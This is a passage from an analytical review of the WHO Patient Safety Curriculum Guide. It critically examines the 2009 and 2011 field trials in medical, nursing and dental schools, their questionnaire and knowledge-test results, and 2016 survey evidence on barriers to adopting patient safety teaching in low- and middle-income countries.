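Before studying Topic 1, students rated their knowledge as low on all seven questions about errors and safety, such as how to report an error. Afterwards they rated it higher at every school that returned both sets of questionnaires. They were also more inclined to think that errors are common, and somewhat more confident about speaking to a colleague who showed too little concern for a patient's safety.

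The students' expectations of working life hardly changed. They still thought it would be difficult to tell others about an error, expected nurses to criticise them for mistakes, and were neutral on whether their country had a safe health system. Their answers changed significantly on only one of the nine questions about the workplace, where they expected slightly less criticism from doctors. With 33 questions in the questionnaire, one or two such changes would be likely by chance, but the same change appeared after Topic 5 and is probably real. More than half of the Topic 1 questionnaires came from first-year students, many of whom had probably spent little time on a ward.

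Topic 5, on learning from errors, had wider effects. Students rated themselves higher on every question about knowledge, what to do when an error happens, and their own influence over safety. Their confidence in dealing with errors rose more than it had after Topic 1. Their scores for intentions rose on every question except whether they planned to learn from other people's mistakes, which already averaged 4.4 out of 5 before the teaching. They still tended to doubt that managers would make it easy to report errors.

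Patey and colleagues give three different counts of the schools behind these results: two in their table of returns, five in the results for the topic and four in the discussion of limitations. Five is almost certainly correct, because the numbers of questionnaires from the five schools (337, 104, 48, 12 and 3) add up to 504, the same total as in the table that lists two schools. But one school supplied two-thirds of the questionnaires, all from fifth-year students.

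The scenario questionnaires gave mixed results. For Topic 6, fifth-year students at one school read a scenario about reporting a critical incident. Afterwards they had stronger intentions to report it, a better idea of how to do so and more confidence that they could. Topic 10 showed improvement on every measure, but from only 24 students. Intentions did not rise for infection control or medication safety. (Patey and colleagues also count Topic 1 among the topics where intentions improved, although their results for it include no questions about intentions.)

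The most likely reason for the lack of change is that students' intentions were already high. Most students will say before any class that they intend to wash their hands. The scenarios also may not have suited the local teaching.

The infection control teaching did change some of the beliefs behind students' intentions. They knew more about what to do, viewed it more favourably, felt more strongly that others expected it of them and were more confident that they could do it. Their sense that the decision was up to them did not increase. In the trial's only student focus group, six fifth-year students at one school similarly said that safety was easy to learn in theory but harder to practise. Since the course, they had noticed staff breaking hand hygiene rules even after training, which they attributed partly to pressure of work. They had also noticed doctors giving many orders by word of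 mouth in emergencies, with little written down.

For five topics, students gave only their opinions, which were mostly favorable. They rated the human factors session an average of 3.99 out of 5 for covering things they needed to learn and 3.46 for coming at the right time. One school lowered the timing average by teaching the topic near the end of the final year.

Teamwork did worst, with students giving an average of 3.04, where 3 is neutral, when asked whether the session had improved their knowledge or skills. This is a concern because the Guide recommends that students learn teamwork (Topic 4) before its three clinical topics. The cause may be the teaching at one school, which supplied most of the answers and averaged 2.97, compared with 3.56 at the other school. The same school supplied 242 of the 259 questionnaires on engaging with patients and carers, so the trial provides little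 evidence of how either topic would go elsewhere.

### What teachers reported

Only five tutors, all at one school, completed the questionnaire about the teaching as a whole. All five found the Guide useful and the material easy to teach, thought it suited local health care and would not have changed anything. But three had taught patient safety before, four had received training for this course and most already knew the topics, so their answers are weak evidence of how well the Guide works for teachers new to the subject.

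Tutors at four schools also answered questions about single topics: 12 on human factors, 11 on infection control (seven of them in one joint answer) and three on medication safety. They generally agreed that students had engaged well, and those who treated patients expected to use some of the content in their own work. Seven of the 12 human factors tutors had never taught the topic, yet the typical answer was that the content was not new to them. Perhaps schools had picked tutors who were already interested in it.

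Their comments were more informative than their scores. Some students of human factors had to discuss an article online. One tutor found this "a bit sterile", and many students posted nothing. A tutor in infection control wrote that the topic was difficult to coordinate because it needed teachers from microbiology, medicine, surgery and anaesthesia. The Guide had warned that integrated teaching could be difficult to coordinate.

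The team also interviewed three lead tutors, who were in charge of introducing the material at their schools. They liked the Guide, and one said that its supporting materials "teach teachers how to teach". A lead tutor had to lobby for teaching hours and a place in the exams, find and train colleagues who cared about the subject, and keep the teaching going. None of the three thought that a school could just print the slides and start. Some colleagues thought that patient safety had nothing to do with them. One lead tutor wanted a champion in each specialty, so that the subject would not depend on a few enthusiasts.

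The lead tutors valued the Guide's cases mainly as models and advised replacing them with examples from the school's own hospitals. Students would recognise local examples more easily, but finding them takes time.

Two of the three lead tutors said that preparing colleagues to teach human factors was particularly difficult because the subject was new to them. One of the three had brought in local human factors experts, and the other two planned to find similar help for the following year. "I need a psychologist," one of them said. The Guide recommends bringing in teachers from outside medicine, but a school without engineers or psychologists nearby may find this hard to do.

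In many of the schools, the lead tutor taught alone or with one or two others, usually in separate modules. The trial therefore provides little evidence about integrated teaching, which the Guide describes as ideal. Tutors wanted to move towards integration, but Patey and colleagues point out that this would require schools to train many more people.

External reviewers of the trial's design had suggested an online discussion board where tutors and students at different schools could share their experiences, but nobody used it. One tutor said a forum for exchanging ideas about teaching and exams would be helpful, so the idea may still have been sound.

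### How far the positive conclusion holds up

Patey and colleagues conclude that the Guide can support the introduction of patient safety teaching, and that students' knowledge had improved in the weeks after the teaching. The second claim goes further than the data, because students rated their own knowledge and were not tested, and medical trainees are poor judges of their own knowledge of patient safety. The WHO's next trial, which Farley, Zheng and colleagues (2015) describe in *Field Test of the World Health Organization Multi-Professional Patient Safety Curriculum Guide*, included a knowledge test.

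The trial also had no control group. Students had other classes and ward placements in the weeks between the two questionnaires, and may have learned about errors there. No comparison school taught patient safety from other materials, so any benefit may have come from teaching the subject at all rather than from using the Guide.

Students may also have worked out which answers their teachers hoped for. It is somewhat reassuring that some answers stayed the same. Students who wanted to please would presumably also have said that it was easy to own up to an error, and they did not. The rise in self-rated knowledge probably reflects some real learning, though it is impossible to say how much.

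Missing questionnaires may also have skewed the results. For Topic 5, fewer than half as many came back after the teaching as before it. If keener students were more likely to answer the second time, the average could rise without anyone changing their mind. The team planned to avoid this problem by using paired t-tests, which compare each student's answers before and after the teaching. But its Topic 1 results combine all 764 questionnaires, 449 from before the teaching and 315 from after it, so at least 134 could not have been paired.

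The questionnaires were largely untested. The team had about six months between the Guide's release and the start of the trial, too little time to test the new scenarios properly. It had already tried the Topic 1 questionnaire on 296 first-year students at a British medical school. In *Year 1 medical undergraduates knowledge of and attitudes to medical error*, Flin, Patey and colleagues (2009) reported that three of its five scales fell below the usual standard for internal consistency, meaning that the questions within each scale were not closely enough related. They also said that its use outside the United Kingdom would need more work. At least seven of the eight schools that returned it in the trial were outside the United Kingdom, and many of their students may have been answering in a second language.

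The main finding, a rise in self-rated knowledge, came from the most consistent of the questionnaire's five scales, which scored 0.88 against a recommended minimum of 0.70. The scale for attitudes to patient safety was the least consistent, at 0.59. Using a questionnaire written by the researchers was normal in the field at the time, and all seven of the earlier courses that Nie and colleagues reviewed had relied on one.

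Nobody knows whether the gains lasted. The team handed out postcards so that students could leave an email address for later contact, but only a few came back, all from one school. No school returned the end-of-trial questionnaire, which asked students to look back on the teaching. Patey's team had followed up its own earlier course at Aberdeen after a year and found that only knowledge and perceived control had improved.

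A later Australian study was more encouraging. *Changing medical student attitudes to patient safety* (2018) describes a course of eight two-hour modules at four medical schools. Researchers questioned the students again 12 months after the course and found that their attitudes had improved on four of nine key points, including the danger of long working hours and the value of teamwork. The small-group tutors had no earlier training in patient safety, so lasting change seems possible without specialist teachers. However, sixteen hours is probably much more teaching than most schools in the WHO trial gave.

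Several of the people involved also had an interest in a good result. Aberdeen, one of the ten schools, ran the evaluation. Walton, who led the writing of the Guide, worked at Sydney, another of the ten. Four of the schools, Aberdeen, Sydney, Riyadh and Buenos Aires, had supplied members of the expert group that advised on the Guide, including Rhona Flin, one of the evaluators. These schools were probably more ready than most to make the Guide work. There is no sign that anyone distorted the results, and Patey and colleagues are open about most of the weaknesses.

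For the same reason, the difficulties these schools reported are more credible than their praise. The schools had little to gain from saying that teachers for human factors were hard to find or that new teaching took a long time to arrange.

The trial's best-supported finding is that medical schools could use the Guide. Ten schools, in countries as different as Nepal and Australia, taught parts of it within two years of its release. Between them, the schools taught all eleven topics, and all ten said they planned to keep and develop the teaching. At every school that asked students about their knowledge both before and after Topic 1, students felt they had known little about patient safety and now knew more. The trial also gives a fair idea of how quickly schools can be expected to introduce the material. Thirteen schools joined, all with a free guide and help from the WHO, and five of them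 taught and evaluated four topics in the time they had.

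## The 2011 edition for five professions and its trial in twelve schools

The first trial covered only medical students. The WHO began work on an edition for other professions in January 2010, four months after the trial started, without waiting for its results. Patey and colleagues reported those results two months before the new edition's launch in October 2011, so the writers can have made little use of them.

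### What changed from the 2009 edition

WHO's *Patient Safety Curriculum Guide* (2011) is for schools of dentistry, medicine, midwifery, nursing and pharmacy. It keeps Part A, Part B and the eleven topics from the 2009 text. A working group from the five professions' international associations and WHO's regions reviewed that text, checked the evidence and rewrote sections for dentists, midwives, nurses and pharmacists. More than 50 experts contributed.

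The world associations of dentists, pharmacists, midwives, nurses and doctors each wrote a foreword, as did four student associations and a WHO patients' programme. Their support could help a nursing lecturer whose colleagues think the Guide is for doctors.

The main reason for a joint edition was that health workers treat patients in teams, but universities usually teach each profession separately. *Educating future leaders in patient safety* (Leotsakos, Ardolino and colleagues, 2014) recommends that students of different professions learn together for part of their training, so that they can work together better later. The paper is partly an advertisement for the guide, since its authors include Walton, Barraclough and WHO staff.

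The new edition takes its cases from several professions and settings. It says that examples could not be found for every profession and asks each faculty to add its own. A pharmacy school, for instance, should add articles and data about pharmacy.

A table in the 2011 edition marks all 22 topics of the Australian framework as included. The 2009 edition had left out several of them, including consent, information technology and continuity of care. The table lists consent under Topic 8, information technology under Topic 2 and continuity of care under Topics 1 and 8. Two topics, on learning and teaching at work, are included only "indirectly". The text beside the table still gives the old count of 16, probably because nobody updated it. A school that needs to teach the safe use of hospital software should read Topic 2 before relying on the table.

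### Copying, adapting and translating the Guide

The WHO's rules for reusing the new edition (WHO, 2011) allow universities and schools to copy it for teaching without asking permission, as long as they change nothing and do not put their own logo beside the WHO's. The WHO also encourages them to adapt it, but if they change anything, they must remove the WHO's logo and print a set sentence crediting the original. Translating the Guide requires permission.

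These rules are looser than the notice in the book, which requires anyone reproducing the text, even for non-commercial use, to apply to the WHO's publishing office. A teacher who reads only the book could easily think that photocopying a chapter requires the WHO's written permission.

Several schools in the 2011 trial reported that the Guide made patient safety more credible to their colleagues, presumably in large part because of the WHO's name. But a school that follows the WHO's advice and adds local cases can no longer show the logo on its slides, though the credit line partly makes up for this.

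Since November 2016, the WHO has issued its publications under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone translate them for non-commercial purposes. The Guide was published before then, and the WHO's open access policy says that earlier works will not be reissued under that licence. The WHO still encourages the use of these works in education and research. Under its staff manual, it decides each request to translate an older work individually and usually signs a contract with the translator.

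The WHO's language service or a regional office can translate a publication, or the WHO can grant the rights to an outside body, as it did for the German edition, *Mustercurriculum Patientensicherheit der Weltgesundheitsorganisation* (2018). The institute of health and nursing science at the Charité, Berlin's university hospital, obtained the rights and edited a translation by a commercial agency in Saarbrücken. The Robert Bosch Stiftung, a German foundation, funded the project, and patient safety organisations in Germany, Austria and Switzerland supported it.

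The German version appeared seven years after the original. Its editors wanted one because the laws and curricula for the health professions in the three countries did not consistently include patient safety. The editors alone are responsible for the quality of the German text, and where it differs from the English, the English version prevails.

Other translations came sooner, and by February 2015 WHO's *Multi-professional Patient Safety Curriculum Guide* page had Chinese, Japanese and Spanish versions. The Spanish version had been requested during the trial, which included schools in Argentina and Mexico.

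### How the second trial worked

Farley and colleagues report the trial of the new edition. The WHO chose 14 schools from those that volunteered, but one in Europe and one in the Western Pacific withdrew because of their academic timetables. That left 12 schools, two in each region.

| WHO region | Schools |
|---|---|
| Africa | Gondar University, Ethiopia; University of Zimbabwe |
| Americas | University of Del Salvador, Argentina; National Autonomous University of Mexico |
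| Eastern Mediterranean | Cairo University, Egypt; University for Sciences and Technology, Jordan |
| Europe | University of Athens, Greece; University of the West of Scotland, United Kingdom |
| South-East Asia | All India Institute of Medical Sciences; University of Peradeniya, Sri Lanka |
| Western Pacific | University of the Philippines; Universiti Kebangsaan Malaysia |

None of the twelve schools taught medical students in the trial. Seven taught nursing, five dentistry, three midwifery and one pharmacy. Those numbers add up to 16, so at most four schools taught more than one profession, and there are no separate results for mixed classes. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence on the main argument for a joint edition, that students of different professions learn patient safety better together.

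Gondar and Del Salvador had also taken part in the first trial, so some people there already knew the Guide. Leotsakos and colleagues mention ten further test sites, but the results below come only from the twelve schools.

Each school agreed to teach at least four topics, as in the first trial. The evaluators interviewed three groups of people, nearly always by telephone:

- executives, who run the schools
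- implementation leads, who organised the teaching and gave interviews near its start and after its end
- the teachers themselves

The interviewers wrote up their notes from recordings and sent them to the people they had interviewed for correction.

Students filled in a questionnaire before the teaching and another after it. The evaluators received 1,410 of the first and 1,036 of the second. Both contained 23 questions from the Aberdeen team's evaluation about students' opinions on patient safety, and a knowledge test, which the first trial had lacked. WHO staff wrote two to four test questions for each topic, and Walton, the Guide's lead author, reviewed them. Each school received questions only on the topics it had chosen.

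The sources disagree slightly about when the trial took place. Farley and colleagues date the teaching from September 2011. According to WHO's *Supporting resources*, the evaluation began in January 2012 and data collection ended that December. If both are right, a school that started early may have given out its "before" questionnaire after students had had some lessons. That would understate the gains, so it is no reason to doubt them.

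### Students' opinions before and after

Farley and colleagues sorted the 23 opinion questions into four areas. For each area, they calculated the share of students who scored 4 or 5 on a five-point scale.

| Area | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge of patient safety | 19.2% | 56.3% |
| Safety of the health system | 28.0% | 41.0% |
| Own influence over safety | 38.0% | 55.9% |
| Attitudes to safety | 93.9% | 95.3% |

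The paper gives two different starting figures for students' influence over safety, 28.0% in the text and 38.0% in the table. The table is almost certainly right. Each student either gave a top score or did not, so the standard deviation, a measure of how much answers vary, follows from the percentage. It should be about 48.5 for 38.0% and about 44.9 for 28.0%, and the table prints 48.6. Whoever wrote the text probably repeated the 28.0% from the area before it. The rise was therefore about 18 percentage points and not 28. (The table has slips of its own. It twice prints a standard deviation of 51.8, when the highest possible value for this kind of answer is about 50.)

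As in the first trial, students' ratings of their own knowledge changed the most. For example, the share who felt they knew how to report an error rose from 21.4% to 49.2%. Attitudes hardly changed because they were already very positive. Before any teaching, 87.0% of students agreed that learning from mistakes leads to improvement.

The score for the health system is harder to interpret. After the teaching, more students thought that medical error is common (56.6%, up from 48.3%), but more also thought that their country has a safe health system (45.0%, up from 37.7%). Both questions count toward the same score, so a rise could mean that students had become more aware of danger or more trusting of the system.

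Students' confidence improved in the second trial. The share who felt able to speak to someone about a safety concern rose from 50.5% to 61.5%, and the share who thought it would be easy to tell others about their own error rose from 42.3% to 49.0%. In the first trial, answers to the question about telling others had barely changed after Topic 1.

Answers to one question about the Guide's central idea, the systems approach, did not improve. Before the teaching, 34.1% of students agreed that it is easier to find someone to blame, and 38.1% did afterwards, a difference small enough to be chance. Some may have been describing the hospitals they knew, but students who had taken in the systems approach might have been expected to agree less often.

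Students also rated the course in the second questionnaire. On the combined scores, 93.3% gave the topics 4 or 5 out of 5, and 82.8% gave the teaching the same marks. They were least happy with the assignments (69.2%), the time allowed for each topic (70.0%) and the methods of assessment (71.8%). The teaching score is a rating of the students' own lecturers, although Farley and colleagues present it as a rating of Part A, which is advice for teachers that students had no reason to read.

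### What students got right

The knowledge test was the biggest improvement over the first trial, because students could not raise their scores just by feeling more confident. The share of correct answers rose from 10.7% to 20.8%.

| Topic | Students before | Correct before | Students after | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What is patient safety? | 508 | 11.5% | 424 | 22.4% |
| 2. Human factors | 45 | 1.5% | 116 | 9.2% |
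| 3. Systems and complexity | 37 | 5.4% | 19 | 29.8% |
| 4. Being an effective team player | 324 | 10.2% | 176 | 20.6% |
| 5. Learning from errors | 226 | 12.1% | 156 | 7.1% |
| 6. Managing clinical risk | 138 | 30.0% | 131 | 27.7% |
| 7. Quality improvement | No school taught it | | | |
| 8. Engaging with patients and carers | 103 | 0.5% | 74 | 10.1% |
| 9. Infection control | 268 | 11.9% | 179 | 46.9% |
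| 10. Invasive procedures | 307 | 15.6% | 231 | 38.1% |
| 11. Medication safety | 325 | 7.7% | 290 | 14.1% |
| All topics | 1,074 | 10.7% | 904 | 20.8% |

Farley and colleagues accurately describe this as a doubling, but students answered just one more question in every ten correctly, and they still got four out of five wrong after the course.

Schools complained that the questions were too hard, and the low scores are consistent with that. Even after the teaching, students scored below the 25% or so expected from random guessing among four options. Either the questions had a different format, or the markers gave no credit for blanks and partly correct answers. Before the teaching, 103 students answered two to four questions each on engaging with patients and scored 0.5%, which is one or two correct answers from the whole group.

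A test this hard is a poor measure of how much students know, because they may have learned many simpler things that it did not cover. It also makes relative gains look dramatic, because even a small improvement on a score near zero is a large percentage increase.

Gains varied widely by topic. The score for infection control rose from 11.9% to 46.9%, and the score for invasive procedures from 15.6% to 38.1%. The score for systems rose more than fivefold, but only 19 students answered those questions afterwards, and they may all have come from one class with a good teacher. The score for clinical risk started highest, at 30.0%, and stayed about the same.

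Scores on learning from errors fell from 12.1% to 7.1%, a statistically significant drop by the paper's own test, which Farley and colleagues do not explain. Perhaps the students who filled in the first questionnaire happened to know more, or the teaching did not match the questions. The course is unlikely to have made students know less about errors, but the result counts against any claim that teaching this topic worked.

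The second trial also raises a doubt about the Aberdeen results for Topic 5 in the first trial, where students rated their own knowledge higher on every question after the topic but took no test. In the second trial, students across all the schools again felt that they knew more about errors. The share who rated their knowledge of the types of error highly rose from 20.3% to 51.1%, but the students who took the test on that topic did worse. The two sets of students are not identical, so the comparison is loose.

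### Whether a change of topics explains the doubling

An overall score can rise without anybody learning anything if more students answer questions on easy topics the second time. In this trial, the number of students answering on human factors rose from 45 to 116, while the number answering on infection control fell from 268 to 179.

To check, one can hold the mix of topics fixed. This means multiplying each topic's score by the number of students who answered on it before the teaching, adding up the results and dividing by 2,281, the total of those numbers. The same weights then go with both sets of scores:

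- before: (508 × 11.5 + 45 × 1.5 + … + 325 × 7.7) ÷ 2,281 = 11.8%
- after: (508 × 22.4 + 45 × 9.2 + … + 325 × 14.1) ÷ 2,281 = 24.1%

The score still doubles, so the change of topics does not explain the rise. If anything, the change made the rise look slightly smaller, since weighting the later scores by the later numbers of students gives 23.1%. These figures are somewhat higher than the published ones because each student counts once for every topic, whereas Farley and colleagues count each student only once.

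By the same arithmetic, infection control and invasive procedures account for a quarter of the weights but 58% of the gain. Without them, the score rises from 11.0% to 17.9%, which is a clear improvement but well short of a doubling.

These are two of the topics health teachers were most likely to know already. Nursing, midwifery and dental students also need to know about infection with or without the Guide, and many were probably learning about it in other classes or on placements during the same months.

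### Other possible explanations

Like the first trial, this one had no control group, so it cannot separate the Guide's effect from that of those other classes, or show that the Guide works better than other materials. Students also saw the same test questions twice, and some may have remembered them or looked up the answers in between.

Farley and colleagues compared everyone who answered the first questionnaire with everyone who answered the second, without matching individual students' answers. The second group had 374 fewer students. If weaker students were more likely to drop out, the average would rise even if no student improved.

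If the 904 students who took the knowledge test after the teaching were all among the 1,074 who took it before, dropouts cannot account for most of the rise in the average score. Even if the 170 who dropped out had all scored zero, the remaining students would have averaged 12.7% before the teaching, against 20.8% after it.

The assumption may not hold, though, because the number of students answering questions on human factors more than doubled. At least 71 of those who answered afterwards had therefore not answered on that topic before. Some classes may have returned only one of the two questionnaires.

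The hardest explanation to exclude is a change in the mix of schools. Overall, 20.4% of students had taken a patient safety course before, but the share ranged from 1.8% at one school to 73.7% at another. If a school with well-prepared students returned more of its second questionnaires than its first, scores would rise in every topic that school taught. Reweighting by topic does not correct for this, and the paper does not give the scores by school needed to do so. Farley and colleagues say that the two samples were similar enough to compare, differing only slightly by region, school and profession.

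The results may also be less precise than the reported statistics imply. Students in the same class share a teacher, a timetable and a hospital, so 200 students from two classes give much less information than 200 from 200 classes. The paper's description of its analysis gives no sign of an adjustment for this.

The WHO was evaluating its own work. The first trial had an outside team, although the WHO paid for it and some of the team had connections with the Guide. In the second, WHO staff wrote the knowledge test, entered the data and published the results, and everyone who wrote the paper worked in or with the department responsible for the Guide. Outside experts reviewed the plans in advance. The paper also reports unfavourable results, including the fall on learning from errors and the topic that nobody taught, so there is little reason to suspect that others were hidden.

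The students probably learned something from the courses, most clearly about infection control and invasive procedures, but it is not known how much of this was due to the Guide. The evaluation did not look at whether the students later treated patients more safely, and many of the teachers thought it was too early to tell.

### The topics that schools avoided

Schools chose topics based on what their students needed, what the students were already learning, and what the staff could teach. Staff knowledge seems to have had a large effect on the choice. No school taught quality improvement, and one explained that it had no teachers who knew enough about it.

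Human factors and systems did little better than quality improvement. All three topics were new to most medical teachers. When the numbers of students who answered on each topic before the teaching are added together, these three account for under 4% of the total, while infection control, invasive procedures and medication safety account for 39%. The exact shares depend on the sizes of a few classes, but the gap is too wide for class size alone to explain.

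When schools choose their own topics, a full timetable and a shortage of teachers both push them towards topics their staff already know, for which they least need a guide. In the first trial, where Topic 1 was compulsory, five schools had taught human factors and two had taught quality improvement. Leotsakos and colleagues write that students need all the topics to become safe clinicians, but none of the twelve schools had taught them all. On average, students who took the knowledge test answered questions on only about two topics.

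Many of the schools did plan to teach all eleven eventually. They expected it to take several years.

### Why dentistry fitted badly

Five of the twelve schools taught dental students, and these schools had more trouble with the Guide than the others did. Farley and colleagues attributed this to the Guide's focus on medical care in hospitals, since most dentists work in small practices outside hospitals.

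Many of the Guide's exercises, such as following a patient from admission to discharge, are also designed for a hospital with wards, several professions and a department that collects incident reports. In a typical dental practice, the patient is treated in one chair and goes home. There may be only a dentist, an assistant and a receptionist, so a student has few handovers to observe. An assistant who wants to report an error may have to report it to the person who made it.

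Other parts carry over easily to dentistry. Dentists also have to clean instruments and wash their hands, and the checks that stop a surgeon from operating on the wrong knee can stop a dentist from pulling the wrong tooth. A dental school could therefore start with infection control and invasive procedures and change only the examples, but it would have to write much of the material on teamwork and incident reporting itself.

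The World Dental Federation worked on the new edition, and its president wrote in his foreword that the result augured well for the future of dentistry. The federation could approve the principles, but lecturers also needed cases set in a dental surgery to teach dental students. The trial revealed a shortage of such cases that endorsements from professional bodies had not brought to light.

Farley and colleagues recommend further changes for dental schools. No later edition appears to make them, and WHO still presents the 2011 text for all five professions on its *Multi-Professional Patient Safety Curriculum Guide* page.

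### What schools thought of the Guide

The people interviewed liked the Guide and valued having everything about patient safety in one place. Some schools had previously taught only parts of the subject, when a teacher happened to think of it. All the schools found the contents suitable for their culture, though several changed the cases. Teachers found the slides and cases most useful, and had more difficulty with the articles and references. Most could manage the English.

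As in the first trial, the complaints are more informative than the praise, and many repeat what lead tutors said then. Teachers knew less about patient safety than their schools had expected and needed more training. Part A helped, but schools thought building the skills would take time. Some teachers resisted, often because of the extra work.

Schools found that fitting patient safety into existing courses could ease the workload. But it also made the subject less visible, so some schools wanted separate courses in the long run. In the first trial, tutors who taught separate modules had wanted to move towards integration. Each group seems to have noticed the drawbacks of its own approach, which fits the 2009 edition's advice that a school can mix the two.

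Nobody wanted to remove a topic, and many suggested more, including particular kinds of care and the role of managers and leaders in safety. Some also asked for a general introduction, although Topic 1 is meant to be one. Accepting every suggestion would have made the Guide longer, when schools were already teaching only a few of its topics.

Some of those interviewed thought the Guide would be hard to teach from in clinics and other places with few resources. The twelve schools had volunteered and had the WHO's support throughout. The trial did not include a school without these advantages, such as a nursing college with one part-time tutor and no reliable internet connection.

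## Uptake in low- and middle-income countries

Most schools in low- and middle-income countries (LMICs), meaning countries below the World Bank's high-income class, had none of the help that the WHO gave to schools in its two trials. In a 2017 *BMJ Open* paper, Liane Ginsburg of York University in Toronto, Neelam Dhingra-Kumar of the WHO and Sir Liam Donaldson, who wrote the Guide's foreword, used two surveys from 2016 to study how far patient safety teaching had spread in LMICs. The findings were mostly discouraging, and they are easier to believe because Dhingra-Kumar and Donaldson had reason to hope for good news about the Guide.

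### Where countries stood in January 2016

The January survey went to officials responsible for patient safety in health ministries and WHO country offices. The 44 who replied each chose the stage that best described the overall situation in their country.

| Stage | What it involves | Officials |
|---|---|---|
| None | The official knows of no patient safety curriculum, or nobody has considered one | 5 |
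| 1. Considering | An organisation decides whether a curriculum fits its values and whether it could manage one | 17 |
| 2. Planning | It chooses leaders, commits resources, shows the curriculum to teachers and sets dates | 13 |
| 3. Delivering | Teachers use the new material and involve colleagues in clinical settings | 5 |
| 4. Embedding | Patient safety and its values run through the whole of health workers' education | 4 |

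A nursing school that has added two lectures on infection control is at the "delivering" stage. To reach the last stage, it would also have to cover patient safety in its other subjects and have ward staff who demonstrate safe practice to students.

The stages describe a single organisation, but the officials had to choose a stage for a whole country. No stage is obviously right for a country where one university is keen on the Guide and forty have never opened it.

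Of 44 people from 27 countries, 30 (68%) said a curriculum was being considered or planned. Ginsburg and colleagues report this as 69% of countries, which is wrong mainly because it counts people, and some came from the same country. The 69% figure probably comes from adding two rounded percentages.

The paper does not give the answers by country, but assuming that officials from the same country always agreed sets limits on the share. If the 14 officials who gave other answers came from 14 different countries, only 13 of the 27 countries (48%) were considering or planning. If they came from just three countries, one for each of the other answers, the share was 24 of 27 (89%). Neither extreme is likely, but "69% of countries" is far more precise than the data allow. A safer statement is that 9 of 44 officials reported that teaching had begun.

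Even the four reports that patient safety is embedded in all training are doubtful. Two of the countries concerned returned the follow-up survey, and both listed several barriers, which would be unexpected if the reports were accurate.

Countries missing from the survey probably taught less patient safety than those that took part. The survey left out the WHO's African region, which has the highest proportion of low-income countries, because of changes in leadership, and its European region because of privacy policies. In the four regions that took part, the WHO first had to find someone responsible for patient safety in each country. All 11 countries in South-East Asia could name such a person, but fewer than half of the 22 in the Western Pacific could, and a country with nobody in charge of patient safety probably teaches little of it.

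Ginsburg and colleagues also wrote to people who had not answered. A quarter replied, and most of those said they had not answered because they knew of no work on a patient safety curriculum. The January survey reached 85 officials, and 9 of the 44 who answered (20%) reported that teaching had begun. If the other 41 had no teaching to report, the share would be 9 of 85 (11%).

### What people closer to the teaching reported

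The officials named 71 people in 26 countries who knew health education well, and they received a more detailed survey in April. Thirty of them answered, as did one person from a middle-income country in Europe. Thirteen of the 31 respondents worked in universities, 13 in health ministries and two in professional councils.

Seventeen said their organisation was going ahead with a patient safety curriculum. Six were still deciding, four had decided against one for now, and four knew of none. This looks much better than the January result, but the officials chose these respondents partly because they were involved in such work or aware of it. The question also did not distinguish schools planning a curriculum from those already teaching one.

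Of the 21 people who answered a question about which curriculum they used, nine named one of the WHO's guides, six had adapted one, and six did not name theirs. At least 15 were therefore using the Guide in some form, which suggests that it had become the usual starting point. The true share may be lower, because WHO offices helped choose the respondents.

Seventeen people reported which topics their organisation had taught:

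- "What is patient safety?": 12
- medication safety: 10
- human factors: 7
- understanding systems: 7
- being an effective team player: 3

As in Farley and colleagues' trial, medication safety was more common than human factors or systems. Teamwork was far less common than in that trial, where it was one of the more popular topics. At least seven of the ten organisations that had taught medication safety had therefore skipped the topic meant to prepare students for it.

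Comments from about half of the respondents suggested that the teaching mostly consisted of brief modules, single lectures or parts of existing courses on clinical safety. Only about 35% to 40% of those who answered, or six or seven people, agreed that their organisation had delivered the curriculum widely, evaluated it and adjusted it.

### Why adoption was slow

In the April survey, 21 people marked which of 23 possible barriers applied to them. The table shows the most common barriers and some less common ones that are relevant to the Guide's design.

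| Barrier | Number out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Teachers have too little training to use the curriculum | 14 |
| The government is not committed to it | 9 |
| The organisation is not committed to it | 9 |
| People inside the organisation do not support it | 8 |
| It fits badly with the wider political and economic context, such as how teachers are paid | 8 |
| It fits badly with the way the school assesses students | 7 |
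| Teachers lack enthusiasm | 7 |
| No influential person leads the work | 6 |
| The timetable has no space | 5 |
| Leaders think outsiders have imposed it and that it is not relevant | 5 |
| It conflicts with the organisation's values | 3 |
| Leaders think it is impossible to implement | 2 |

Untrained teachers are the most frequently named problem by a clear margin. Almost the same share of respondents named it in the 2012 North American survey that Jain and colleagues cite, so the problem is not limited to poorer countries.

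With only 21 respondents, the order of the other barriers means little. Even if they had been a random sample, nine of them naming a barrier would be compatible with a true share of about 24% to 63%. A sample with more teachers might also have produced a different list, because Ginsburg and colleagues found that administrators blamed a lack of support from teachers, while teachers blamed a lack of resources from those above them.

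Surprisingly, only five people said the timetable had no space. Perhaps the Guide's small topics worked as intended, and organisations that used them found room. But many respondents worked in ministries and may never have had to fit a new lecture into a timetable.

Only five said that their leaders saw the curriculum as a foreign imposition. This is encouraging for an international body that wants countries to share teaching materials, though the survey could easily have missed resentment. A school that had rejected the Guide as foreign would be unlikely to have a patient safety curriculum expert for an official to recommend. The question also combined two complaints, that outsiders had imposed the curriculum and that it did not suit local conditions, so someone who held only one of these views might have left the box unticked.

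### Three proposals and the evidence for them

Ginsburg and colleagues propose three actions:

- teach patient safety to the leaders of universities, hospitals, accrediting bodies and funders, so that they can press for change
- concentrate the curriculum on safety science and on skills such as teamwork, adapt it to local conditions and develop ways to assess it
- make patient safety a condition of accreditation, as the Australian Medical Council and the UK's General Medical Council do

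They suggest that leadership may be the most important of these, but their data support this only weakly. Although 16 of the 17 people who answered questions about planning said that a person or team with enough authority was already leading the work, fewer than half said that teachers had received high-quality training or that the work had its own funding.

The survey gives no reason to put leaders ahead of teachers, and training for ordinary teachers does not get an action of its own. The 17 may have reached the planning stage because they had leaders, whom undecided organisations may lack, and nine of the 21 did complain that their organisation was not committed.

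The proposal about content has better support, since fewer than half of the organisations had taught human factors, systems or teamwork. However, teachers' lack of preparation is the main barrier, and it is greatest for these topics.

The case for accreditation rests mostly on evidence from outside the survey. None of the survey's 23 barriers directly concerned accreditation, and the two examples come from rich countries whose regulators can check what schools do. Nine complaints about government commitment and eight about the wider context, which included the regulation of health workers, give the case some support but do not prove it.

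A list of barriers cannot show that removing one of them would lead to more teaching. To test that, researchers would have to compare countries where teaching began with countries where it stalled, but the sample was too small even to compare low-income with middle-income countries. Ginsburg and colleagues therefore call for case studies of places with few resources that have had some success.

### Planning at a university in Islamabad

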